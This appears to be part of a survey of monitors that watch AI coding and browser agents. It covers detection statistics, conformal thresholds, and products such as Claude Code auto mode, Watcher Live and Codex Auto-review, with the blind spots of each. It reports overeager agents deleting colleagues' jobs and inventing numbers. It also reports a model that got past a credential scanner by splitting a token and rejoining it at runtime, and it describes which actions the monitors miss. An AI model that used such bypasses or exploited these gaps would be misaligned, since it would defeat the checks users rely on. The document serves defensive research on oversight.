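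Dubey injected failures into live runs and tested the monitor on nine sets of these runs. It caught 48 to 100 per cent of loops, depending on the set, but at most 20 per cent of cases where the agent received the wrong document. Its advantage over a simpler method, which judges each step by its distance from healthy ones, was larger when the run continued for longer after the failure began. The monitor caught 40 percentage points more failures than the simpler method when the run continued for at least nine steps, but only 9 points more when it ended within three.

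That dependence on time makes the monitor less effective on runs from other projects. In AFTraj-2K, a public collection of agent runs, 61 per cent of failures ended within three steps. The monitor's AUROC was 0.745, so it often ranked failures above healthy runs. But with a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of healthy runs, it caught only 4.8 per cent of failures, about as many as flagging 5 per cent of runs at random would have caught.

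Of these researchers, Dubey came closest to testing confident errors separately, by looking at numbers that agents had invented without prompting. The monitor caught one of three such cases. In one such run, the score stayed flat because the invented number changed nothing else in the agent's behaviour. Dubey then planned a larger study that required at least ten cases, but only two turned up in 55 runs, so it supports no conclusion. On ATBench, another public collection, the monitor caught 51 per cent of runs in which the agent used excessive privileges and 4 per cent of those with inaccurate information.

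When Dubey removed the token probabilities on four sets of runs, the monitor's AUROC did not change, so the agent's own uncertainty added nothing to the other evidence from its behaviour. Deterministic checks, such as recomputing a total from the tool results, caught 60 per cent of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54 per cent of failures and flagged 17 per cent of healthy runs.

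Dubey also found that returning a flagged run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and continuing from there with feedback, rescued 45 per cent of failures. Simply sampling again rescued 16 per cent. The most effective feedback gave only the name of the failed check, without the correct values.

### Finding the faulty step

Repairing a run is easier if the monitor identifies which step went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well models identify the responsible agent and the decisive step in failed runs by groups of agents. Dubey cites success rates from it of 53.5 per cent for the agent but only 14.2 per cent for the step.

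A monitor can look for an error by reading the whole record of a run at once, by checking it step by step, or by binary search, in which it repeatedly decides which half of the remaining steps contains the error. For a run of 16 steps, binary search takes four decisions, while checking every step could take 16. But one wrong decision sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. If each decision is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four will be right only 41 per cent of the time.

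AgentForesight, the project behind AFTraj-2K, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to look for the decisive error during the run. Dubey reports that the model scores 66.4 out of 100 on a measure that requires identifying the exact step, and does not claim to match that score. AgentForesight needs a language model to read the run at every step, whereas Dubey's monitor takes less than a millisecond.

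Naming one faulty step can also be somewhat arbitrary. For `ranker-eval`, the faulty step could be the deletion or the earlier point where the agent chose a job without looking up its owner. A benchmark that accepts only the deletion would penalise a monitor that pointed to the missing lookup, although that answer would be more useful for repairing the run. The success rates above also average over all failures, so they don't show whether models can locate confident errors.

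### What 95 per cent accuracy can hide

Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a much more encouraging figure in *AutoRAS*. The paper's system designs groups of agents automatically, using feedback from a language model that reads each finished run. The model answers nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent repeated steps, lost earlier information or left the task. Yue and colleagues labelled 100 runs by hand, giving 900 answers to compare. GPT-4o-mini agreed with 94.9 per cent of the hand-labelled answers, and three stronger models agreed with 96.2 to 96.6 per cent.

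Whether this is good depends on how many of the 900 correct answers were "yes", which Yue and colleagues do not report. If failures were rare, a monitor could score well by always answering "no". GPT-4o-mini gave about 46 wrong answers. The table shows what this would mean for three possible shares of "yes":

| Share of "yes" | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Highest possible miss rate for GPT-4o-mini |
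|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 100% |
| 11% | 89% | 46% |
| 20% | 80% | 26% |

The 11 per cent in the middle row comes from another of their experiments, in which they replaced the monitor with one that answered "yes" at random 11 per cent of the time. They don't explain why they chose 11 per cent. If it matches the share of failures in the labelled runs, GPT-4o-mini was about 6 percentage points more accurate than a monitor that always answered "no". GPT-4o-mini could then have missed anywhere from none to nearly half of the failures, depending on how many of its 46 mistakes were false alarms.

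With the random monitor, AutoRAS's accuracy on MMLU questions fell only from 83.0 to 81.2 per cent, a difference of about three of the 153 test questions. Good results from the whole system therefore aren't strong evidence that its monitor is accurate.

The 900 labels don't measure confident errors. The agents answered multiple-choice and maths questions, but none of the nine questions the monitor answers is about whether the agents' answer is correct. If a group of agents followed its instructions, checked its work and agreed on a wrong answer, a perfect monitor would still answer "no" to all nine.

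### Setting the threshold

Most of these monitors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* recommends severity scores over yes-or-no verdicts when a user reviews a batch of finished runs, because the user can then choose the threshold for an alarm, such as a score of 7 or more. But the user can't tell from a severity score of 7 how many good runs they will have to review.

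Conformal methods set the threshold from past cases so that an error rate stays below a chosen limit on average. Huang and colleagues use a conformal method to limit false alarms. They apply the monitor to successful runs held out of training, and can then compare a new run with these.

Suppose we have 19 successful runs and the limit on false alarms is 10 per cent of such runs. We record the highest score in each run, sort the 19 values, and use the eighteenth lowest as the threshold. If a new successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, so the probability of a false alarm is 2/20, or 10 per cent. We use the highest score in each run because a monitor that checks many steps has many chances to raise a false alarm.

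The 10 per cent is an average over all the sets of 19 runs we could have drawn. A particular set may give a threshold that is too low. With 19 runs, there is about an 8 per cent chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 20 per cent. Using more runs reduces that chance.

Conformal risk control extends this idea to other losses, including missed errors. Let *R*(*θ*) be the average loss on *n* past cases when the alarm threshold is *θ*. For misses, the past cases are known errors, and the loss is 1 for each error that scores below *θ* and 0 for the others. Let *B* be the largest possible loss for one case and *α* the limit. The method chooses the highest *θ* for which

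*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*(*θ*) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

The second term assigns the new case the worst possible loss. With 39 known errors and a limit of 10 per cent, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/40 ≤ 0.1, so the threshold may miss at most three of the 39. With nine known errors, it may miss none. With eight, no threshold meets the condition, because even zero misses gives 1/9, or 11 per cent. A limit of 1 per cent requires at least 99 known errors.

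The loss can also reflect how serious an error is. If a lost job counts as 1 and a wasted hour of computing as 0.2, the total loss over the 39 cases may be at most 3, so the monitor could miss three lost jobs or 15 wasted hours. The method requires that the loss never rises as the threshold falls. Misses meet this condition, but false alarms can increase as the threshold falls, so one threshold can't always keep both within their limits.

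This guarantee holds on average across all errors, not for each kind of error. Suppose the 39 known errors include 36 on which the agent's samples vary and 3 self-consistent errors, which the agent repeats in every sample. A monitor that catches all 36 and misses all 3 still meets the 10 per cent limit exactly. To control misses on self-consistent errors, a developer has to collect at least nine of them and calibrate on them separately. If the monitor's score can't distinguish them from good actions, this calibration will lower the threshold until the monitor flags most good actions too.

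### Testing at every step

E-valuator, a competing method, limits false alarms while a run is in progress, however long the run lasts. If a monitor tested each of 20 steps separately, with an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm at each step, 88 per cent of successful runs would have at least one false alarm.

E-valuator avoids this by accumulating evidence. At each step, it takes the score from a verifier, such as a language model that rates the agent's work. It then asks how much more common that score is in failed runs than in successful ones. Suppose the verifier gives only two scores:

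| Score | Successful runs | Failed runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Suspect | 20% | 60% | 3 |

The method starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it by the ratio for each step. In a successful run, the average ratio is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1, so the value doesn't tend to grow. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the value ever reaches 1/*α* in a successful run to *α*. For a limit of 10 per cent, the alarm threshold is 10. If the scores are suspect, normal, suspect and suspect, the value becomes 3, 1.5, 4.5 and then 13.5, which raises the alarm at the fourth step.

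The ratios in this example assume that each score is independent of the earlier ones. If the scores are dependent, each ratio has to take the earlier scores into account. A developer also has to estimate the ratios from past runs, and the limit may not hold if the estimates are poor.

This approach's limit on false alarms doesn't depend on how long past runs were, which is an advantage over a threshold based on the highest score in each run. But the limit doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches anything, since a monitor that never raises an alarm also meets it. If a verifier gives confident errors the same scores as good actions, the value won't tend to rise on them.

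### When the agent or its tasks change

Both kinds of conformal threshold assume that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new model, a new tool or a different kind of task can break this assumption. E-valuator has the same problem because its ratios come from past runs.

Dubey calibrated a monitor on Qwen2.5-7B and then used it on Llama-3.1-8B, with matching tasks and tools. It flagged 75 per cent of healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.89. The method could therefore work on either model, but the Qwen calibration did not transfer to Llama. Huang and colleagues have not yet measured how PrefixGuard performs on unseen agents and tasks.

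The mix of errors can change as well. If 40 per cent of a better agent's errors are self-consistent, the monitor in the example with 39 known errors will miss 40 per cent of them, up from about 8 per cent. The false-alarm rate might not change, so a developer who tracked only false alarms wouldn't notice the increase.

The monitor can also change the runs it judges. When LivePlan gives advice, the agent changes its approach, and later steps may differ from those in unmonitored runs. A developer should therefore calibrate the monitor on runs in which it was active.

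Recalibration needs runs known to be healthy, and confident errors make those runs harder to identify. If nobody notices that the agent deleted a colleague's job, that run may be counted as healthy. If it has a high score, it can raise the threshold and make the monitor less likely to flag the next such deletion. A developer can reduce this risk by checking some of the supposedly healthy runs against evidence the agent didn't use, such as records of who owned each job.

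## Action monitors in use: how they are built and what they miss

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apollo Research have built action monitors into products. The best documented is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model decides whether to allow most of the commands that users would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic found that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests for approval. Other users avoided the requests by turning off all permission checks.

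### From tool call to verdict

Auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers. The first covers calls to tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files. These calls run immediately, as do calls that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as one that allows a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broader rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the monitor. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval.

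The second tier covers edits to files inside the project. These also run without a check, because the user can review and undo them through version control. The third tier covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, and is the only tier in which a model examines the action.

The model does this in up to two stages. In the first, it answers with a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". The action runs unless the model flags it. If it does, the second stage gives the model the same input with a different final instruction, and the model reasons step by step before deciding. The second stage can reuse nearly all the computation from the first, which limits the extra computation needed.

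In both stages, the model works from more than twenty rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions and instructions for reading the user's intent. One rule covers changes to jobs that the agent didn't create. Under the instructions on intent, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user who says "clean up my branches" has not authorised the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

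In the running example, the agent's command to list the cluster's jobs would reach the monitor and probably pass the first stage. The command to delete `ranker-eval` should fail both stages, because the user never named that job.

### What the monitor doesn't read

The monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes what the agent writes to the user because a claim such as "this job is definitely yours" might lead the monitor to allow a bad deletion. It also removes tool results, which can contain hostile instructions. Including both made the monitor worse on a set of real overeager actions. Giving the monitor only the tool calls, without the user's messages, produced the fewest misses, but the monitor then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

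Auto mode's monitor therefore has a separate context from the agent's, which should protect it from self-attribution bias. It didn't always have separate weights, because the monitor originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent could run on that model too. The monitor also has less evidence than the agent because it doesn't receive the results of the agent's lookups.

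Suppose the agent lists the jobs on the cluster and then deletes job 4417. The monitor receives both commands but not the resulting list, so it can't tell whether job 4417 is the user's, a colleague's or a number the agent invented. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation and accepts it in return for better protection against hostile instructions.

Anthropic has since given the monitor some facts about the environment. The monitor now receives the state of the repository before the agent runs a git command that could discard unsaved work. It also checks whether uploaded code is going to a public or private destination. These facts don't depend on how the agent describes its action, so the monitor's evidence is partly separate from the agent's. Anthropic doesn't describe a similar check for who owns a cluster job.

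There is some evidence that the extra facts help. Apollo Research inserted harmful actions into real coding sessions and shared some of the ones that auto mode missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more context about the environment. Apollo then retested it, partly on cases Anthropic had never had access to, and the overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Because Apollo designed the cases to defeat the monitor, neither figure is an estimate of how often the monitor misses honest mistakes.

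### After a block

When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and the reason instead of a tool result, and is told to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it stops.

The agent therefore usually has to retry only once after a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of good actions, as in Anthropic's test, it would raise twenty false alarms in about 5,000 checked actions on average. Three in a row are more likely than they would be if false alarms were independent, because the agent's next attempt often resembles the last. In a test by Ji and colleagues, agents whose commands to restart services were wrongly blocked tried again one service at a time, which led to more false alarms.

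The agent can also pass part of its work to a subagent, which receives the first agent's instructions in place of the user's messages. If the first agent tells the subagent to delete `ranker-eval`, the deletion looks like something the user requested, although the first agent only guessed that the user wanted it. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions at the handover, when the monitor can still compare them with what the user said. It also reviews the subagent's actions when the work is returned.

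### Fewer false alarms, more misses

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Measure | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only actions that the first has flagged, so it can remove alarms but not add them. It removed about 95 per cent of the false alarms. It also removed about 11 per cent of the correct alarms on overeager actions, which raised the miss rate.

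A miss rate of 17 per cent on 52 actions means that the monitor missed nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. (The first stage's 6.6 per cent doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.)

The measured miss rate may also be too low because of how Anthropic collected the 52 actions. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. If an agent deleted a colleague's job and nobody noticed, the set couldn't include it. The set therefore probably contains too few errors that look right to both the agent and the user.

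To see what these rates mean in use, suppose that 20 of every 10,000 checked actions are dangerous. (Anthropic doesn't report the real number.)

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | 19 | 17 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms | about 850 | about 40 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 2% | 30% |

Even with both stages, most alarms are false, although the monitor wrongly blocks only one good action in 250.

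The second stage prevents about 810 false alarms but lets through about two more dangerous actions. It is worth using if one missed action does less harm than about 390 false alarms. If each false alarm wastes a retry, the second stage is clearly worth using when a missed action would delete a scratch file, but the first stage alone might be the better monitor when a missed action could destroy a production database. Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

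### Danger recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but mistakenly treated something in the session as the user's consent. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes). The monitor treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history of the code and can destroy other people's work. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the monitor's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

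Better recognition of dangerous commands would therefore have prevented few of these misses. The monitor needs to judge more accurately how far the user's permission extends. This judgement doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, which helps in catching confident errors. But the monitor can make the same mistake as the agent, since both have to interpret the same short request.

The monitor usually allows an action that the user has clearly permitted. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call it tested when the user's own message contained the instruction to make the call. However, Anthropic designed the monitor never to approve sending code or secrets outside the organisation, even at the user's request.

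### When similar targets sit side by side

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned that the monitor might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if the monitor lacked context about the environment. Ji and colleagues tested both conditions together. They wrote 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. A typical request was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", on a simulated cluster that also ran jobs for other people and other tickets.

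The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected a target outside the user's request, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81 per cent).

| Actions | Wrong actions allowed | Right actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| File edits inside the project | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| Actions the monitor checked | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |

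Part of the gap between 81 and 17 per cent comes from the exemption for file edits. When agents couldn't find the usual command for a task, they often edited the file where the test environment recorded its jobs or stored objects. That file was inside the project, so the edit ran unchecked. The exemption may matter less in ordinary software projects, which seldom keep a cluster's live job list in a file, than in projects whose files control real infrastructure.

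The monitor also missed 70 per cent of the wrong actions it did check. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the test, which deliberately places right and wrong targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's 52 actions came from everyday work. They say the two miss rates are not directly comparable and don't contradict each other.

The monitor's limited evidence probably contributes too. In this test, whether an action was wrong depended on the owner, the ticket and the queue. An agent can look these up, but the monitor doesn't receive the results. Ji and colleagues note that to verify authorisation properly, the monitor would have to reason about the state of the environment, which it is designed to avoid.

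The job cancellations are the closest match to the deletion of `ranker-eval`. Auto mode allowed 17 of 32 wrong actions on jobs, or 53 per cent. Excluding file edits, the monitor checked 47 of these actions. It blocked 15 of the 30 wrong ones (half) and 6 of the 17 right ones (about a third), a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic says auto mode blocks a deletion when the agent has picked the job by the similarity of its name, but in this test it did so inconsistently.

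The monitor also missed 94 per cent of wrong actions when the request concerned a single named target, but 78 per cent when it covered a wide range of targets. A command that deletes four jobs looks more suspicious than a command that deletes one. But the mix of tasks also differed between these groups, which explains part of the gap. When the target was in a production system, misses fell from 88 to 75 per cent, but false alarms rose from 9 to 35 per cent. Higher stakes mostly made the monitor flag more actions, whether right or wrong, much as a lower alarm threshold would.

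With auto mode, the agent completed 32.8 per cent of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7 per cent when all its actions ran unchecked. That is a difference of four tasks out of 128, with one run of each. A language model labelled the actions as right or wrong, and a person agreed with 44 of the 50 labels they checked. The results are for the monitor as it was in April 2026, before Anthropic gave it more context.

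### How people do on the same commands

The alternative to a monitor like this is usually a person who approves each action. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked it 13.6 per cent of the time. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

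Anthropic reports enough to reconstruct how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Combining auto mode with human review would have helped very little, because testers blocked only six (5 per cent) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They blocked 15 per cent of the commands it caught, so the ones it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well, although six cases are too few to be sure.

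Testers also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate didn't change. Real users seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented, but only 3 per cent of its requests to run an action.

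These results come from the company that makes auto mode, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Auto mode missed 11 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent of the real overeager actions and 70 per cent of the wrong actions it checked in the test by Ji and colleagues. Auto mode seems to miss more when the text of a command reveals less about its danger. People may lose less accuracy on such commands if they know which job is theirs, but the testers were working in an unfamiliar environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands each side blocked in the study, and a monitor that blocked everything would have caught all the dangerous ones.

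A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode.

This doesn't show that auto mode reduces harm per session. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of 1,000 manual sessions and 300 of 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions. Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions its systems flagged in either mode. Users also chose the mode themselves, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

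Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and small-team plans in August 2026. The latest edition of *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which covers a November version, lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The test results above apply only to Claude Code. In other apps, an agent might send messages or change calendars. The user's permission may be just as vague there, and version control can't undo a mistake.

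### Running a command before approving it

Some errors don't show in either the request or the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs `make clean` to remove temporary files. A project file called the Makefile determines what this command deletes, which may be only the temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another. A monitor that reads only the command can't distinguish these cases.

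The Caper system first runs the agent's command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It then gives a language model a short report of what changed, which files the command read, and what it tried to contact. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with auto mode inside Claude Code on two sets of tasks. In the first set, called SABER, an ordinary development request could lead to harm such as lost data or a leaked password. In the second, the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file.

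| Monitor in Claude Code | Harm on SABER | Harm with hidden effects |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% |

Both monitors used GPT-5.6 Luna and the agent used GLM-5.3-Flash, so these figures compare the designs and don't measure auto mode with Anthropic's own models. Without any monitor, harm occurred in 19.7 per cent of the SABER tasks and 71.6 per cent of the tasks with hidden effects. In those runs the agent ran under a different program, which may explain part of auto mode's small advantage over them.

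Each task with a hidden effect had a safe twin, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The twins show why the evidence matters more than the monitor's caution. These results are for Caper outside Claude Code, where the same model received different information:

| What the model received | Harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
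| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without observed effects, the model prevented harm by flagging nearly every action. When it predicted the effects from the command and related files, it prevented more harm but was no more selective. When it received the actual changes, it allowed almost all the safe twins. In one task, a database command also deleted three tables. The report of the changes showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough for the model to block the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the command that the user needed.

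This method would help less with `ranker-eval`. The deletion takes effect on the cluster, outside the isolated copy, so Caper could report only that the command had tried to contact the cluster, not who owned the job. If the command did reach the cluster, restoring the copy wouldn't bring the job back.

### Scoring the loss of control

Watcher Live, a monitor from Apollo Research, works with Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Like auto mode, it starts with checks that take little compute. Fixed rules approve or deny 55 per cent of actions. A small, fast model then examines the rest and escalates about 6 per cent of all actions to a stronger model, which makes the final decision. By default, these models are GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 4.7, so at least one comes from a different developer than the agent's model.

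Watcher Live rates each action from 1 to 10 for how much control the user would lose over the agent or its environment. The rating takes into account whether the user authorised the action, who it affects and whether anyone can undo it. The user sets the score at which the monitor blocks an action.

Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that the default version caught 92.9 per cent of actions of severity 8 to 10 and blocked none of severity 1 to 3. These results leave out severities 4 to 7, where the decisions are hardest. Apollo rates restarting a shared service in a way that kills colleagues' running jobs as severity 7. Deleting `ranker-eval` would probably rate about the same, so the 92.9 per cent figure is little evidence of whether Watcher Live would catch it. Apollo made the test cases by inserting failures into real sessions, and agents' own mistakes may be less obvious.

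Apollo and Anthropic reached opposite conclusions about whether a monitor should read the agent's messages. Removing the messages made Apollo's monitor worse, while adding both the messages and the tool results made Anthropic's worse. The tool results may have caused that decline. The tests also differed. An agent that makes its own mistake often explains why the action is a good idea, which can mislead a monitor. When a researcher inserts a bad action into a session, the agent's earlier messages may instead make it stand out. In Apollo's tests, removing tool results reduced accuracy only slightly and saved a lot of computation.

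### Reviewing only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex checks far fewer actions. Codex works without review inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks its access to the network. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent decides whether to allow it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 in the sandbox and requested approval for the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of those and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

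Auto-review caught 90.3 per cent of synthetic overeager actions, such as transferring data or weakening security without permission. It also approved 99.1 per cent of real requests that users had approved. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because people approve nearly everything. If a user carelessly approved a bad action and Auto-review did too, the test counted this as a success.

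The reviewer assesses the likely harm and the user's intent, and it approves risky actions that the user has explicitly requested. It can also run limited read-only checks, so it might be able to look up a job's owner if it had access to the cluster's records.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a user can overrule a denial, but the approval covers only one retry of exactly the same action, and the reviewer checks that retry again. This rule could prevent a mistake that Anthropic found, in which the monitor treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

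### Watching the whole sequence

A check on each action can miss a problem that only appears over several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to read a solution it had no permission to access. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained a login token. The model then bypassed the block through steps that could each look acceptable on their own, splitting the token into two pieces and rejoining them when the program ran.

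OpenAI paused its internal use of the model and added a monitor that reads the entire run as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low severity. OpenAI gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, which makes the comparison less exact.

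One of the low-severity misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a machine, but it timed out before doing anything. If the severity rating took the timeout into account, it partly measured luck. Apollo's scale rates actions by their expected harm, so the same command might have scored higher on it.

A monitor that reads the whole run could help catch the overeager agent from the first section, which looks up the owner of `ranker-eval`, finds a colleague's name and deletes the job anyway. The lookup and the deletion together show that the agent had the information and ignored it. An agent that never looked up the owner hasn't bypassed anything, so there is less reason for this monitor to stop it.

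### Comparing an action with the user's goal

Google built its monitor for an agent that uses the Chrome web browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, identifies the main new threat as hostile instructions hidden in web content. One of Google's defences is the User Alignment Critic, a second model based on Gemini that checks whether each proposed action fits the user's goal, according to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*. The critic is isolated from untrusted web content. Google Cloud describes it as a high-trust model whose design draws partly on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind research project.

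This is similar to how InferAct compares the agent's apparent task with the user's request. This approach could catch some honest mistakes as well as hijacked actions. For example, if a user asks for a table on Friday and the agent's booking request says Thursday, the monitor can detect the mismatch. But because an isolated monitor can't read the web page, it would miss the mistake if the booking request contained only a code for the time slot and only the page linked that code to Thursday.

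### Errors that break no rule

These monitors examine different actions and ask different questions:

| Monitor | What it checks | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Most actions except reading files and editing the project | Is this dangerous, and did the user authorise it? |
| Watcher Live | Actions that its fixed rules don't settle | How much control would the user lose? |
| Auto-review | Requests to act outside the sandbox | Could this do serious harm, and did the user ask for it? |
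| OpenAI's sequence monitor | The run so far | Is the agent bypassing a limit? |
| User Alignment Critic | Each proposed browser action | Does this fit the user's goal? |

Only the User Alignment Critic comes close to checking whether an action is correct. The others check whether it is authorised or harmful, which can still be enough to catch an incorrect action. Auto mode, for example, can block the deletion of `ranker-eval` without determining who owns the job.

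An incorrect action that is harmless by these standards will usually pass. Suppose the user asks an agent to change how a program rounds prices, and the agent confidently changes the function that rounds weights. Auto mode doesn't check the edit because the file is inside the project. Auto-review doesn't check it because the agent never leaves the sandbox. Watcher Live gives ordinary edits its lowest severity score, and OpenAI's sequence monitor looks for bypassed limits, which this edit doesn't involve. Apollo Research deliberately leaves many coding and research errors to slower monitors, such as one that reviews code before a team merges it, because catching these errors a few minutes later does little harm.
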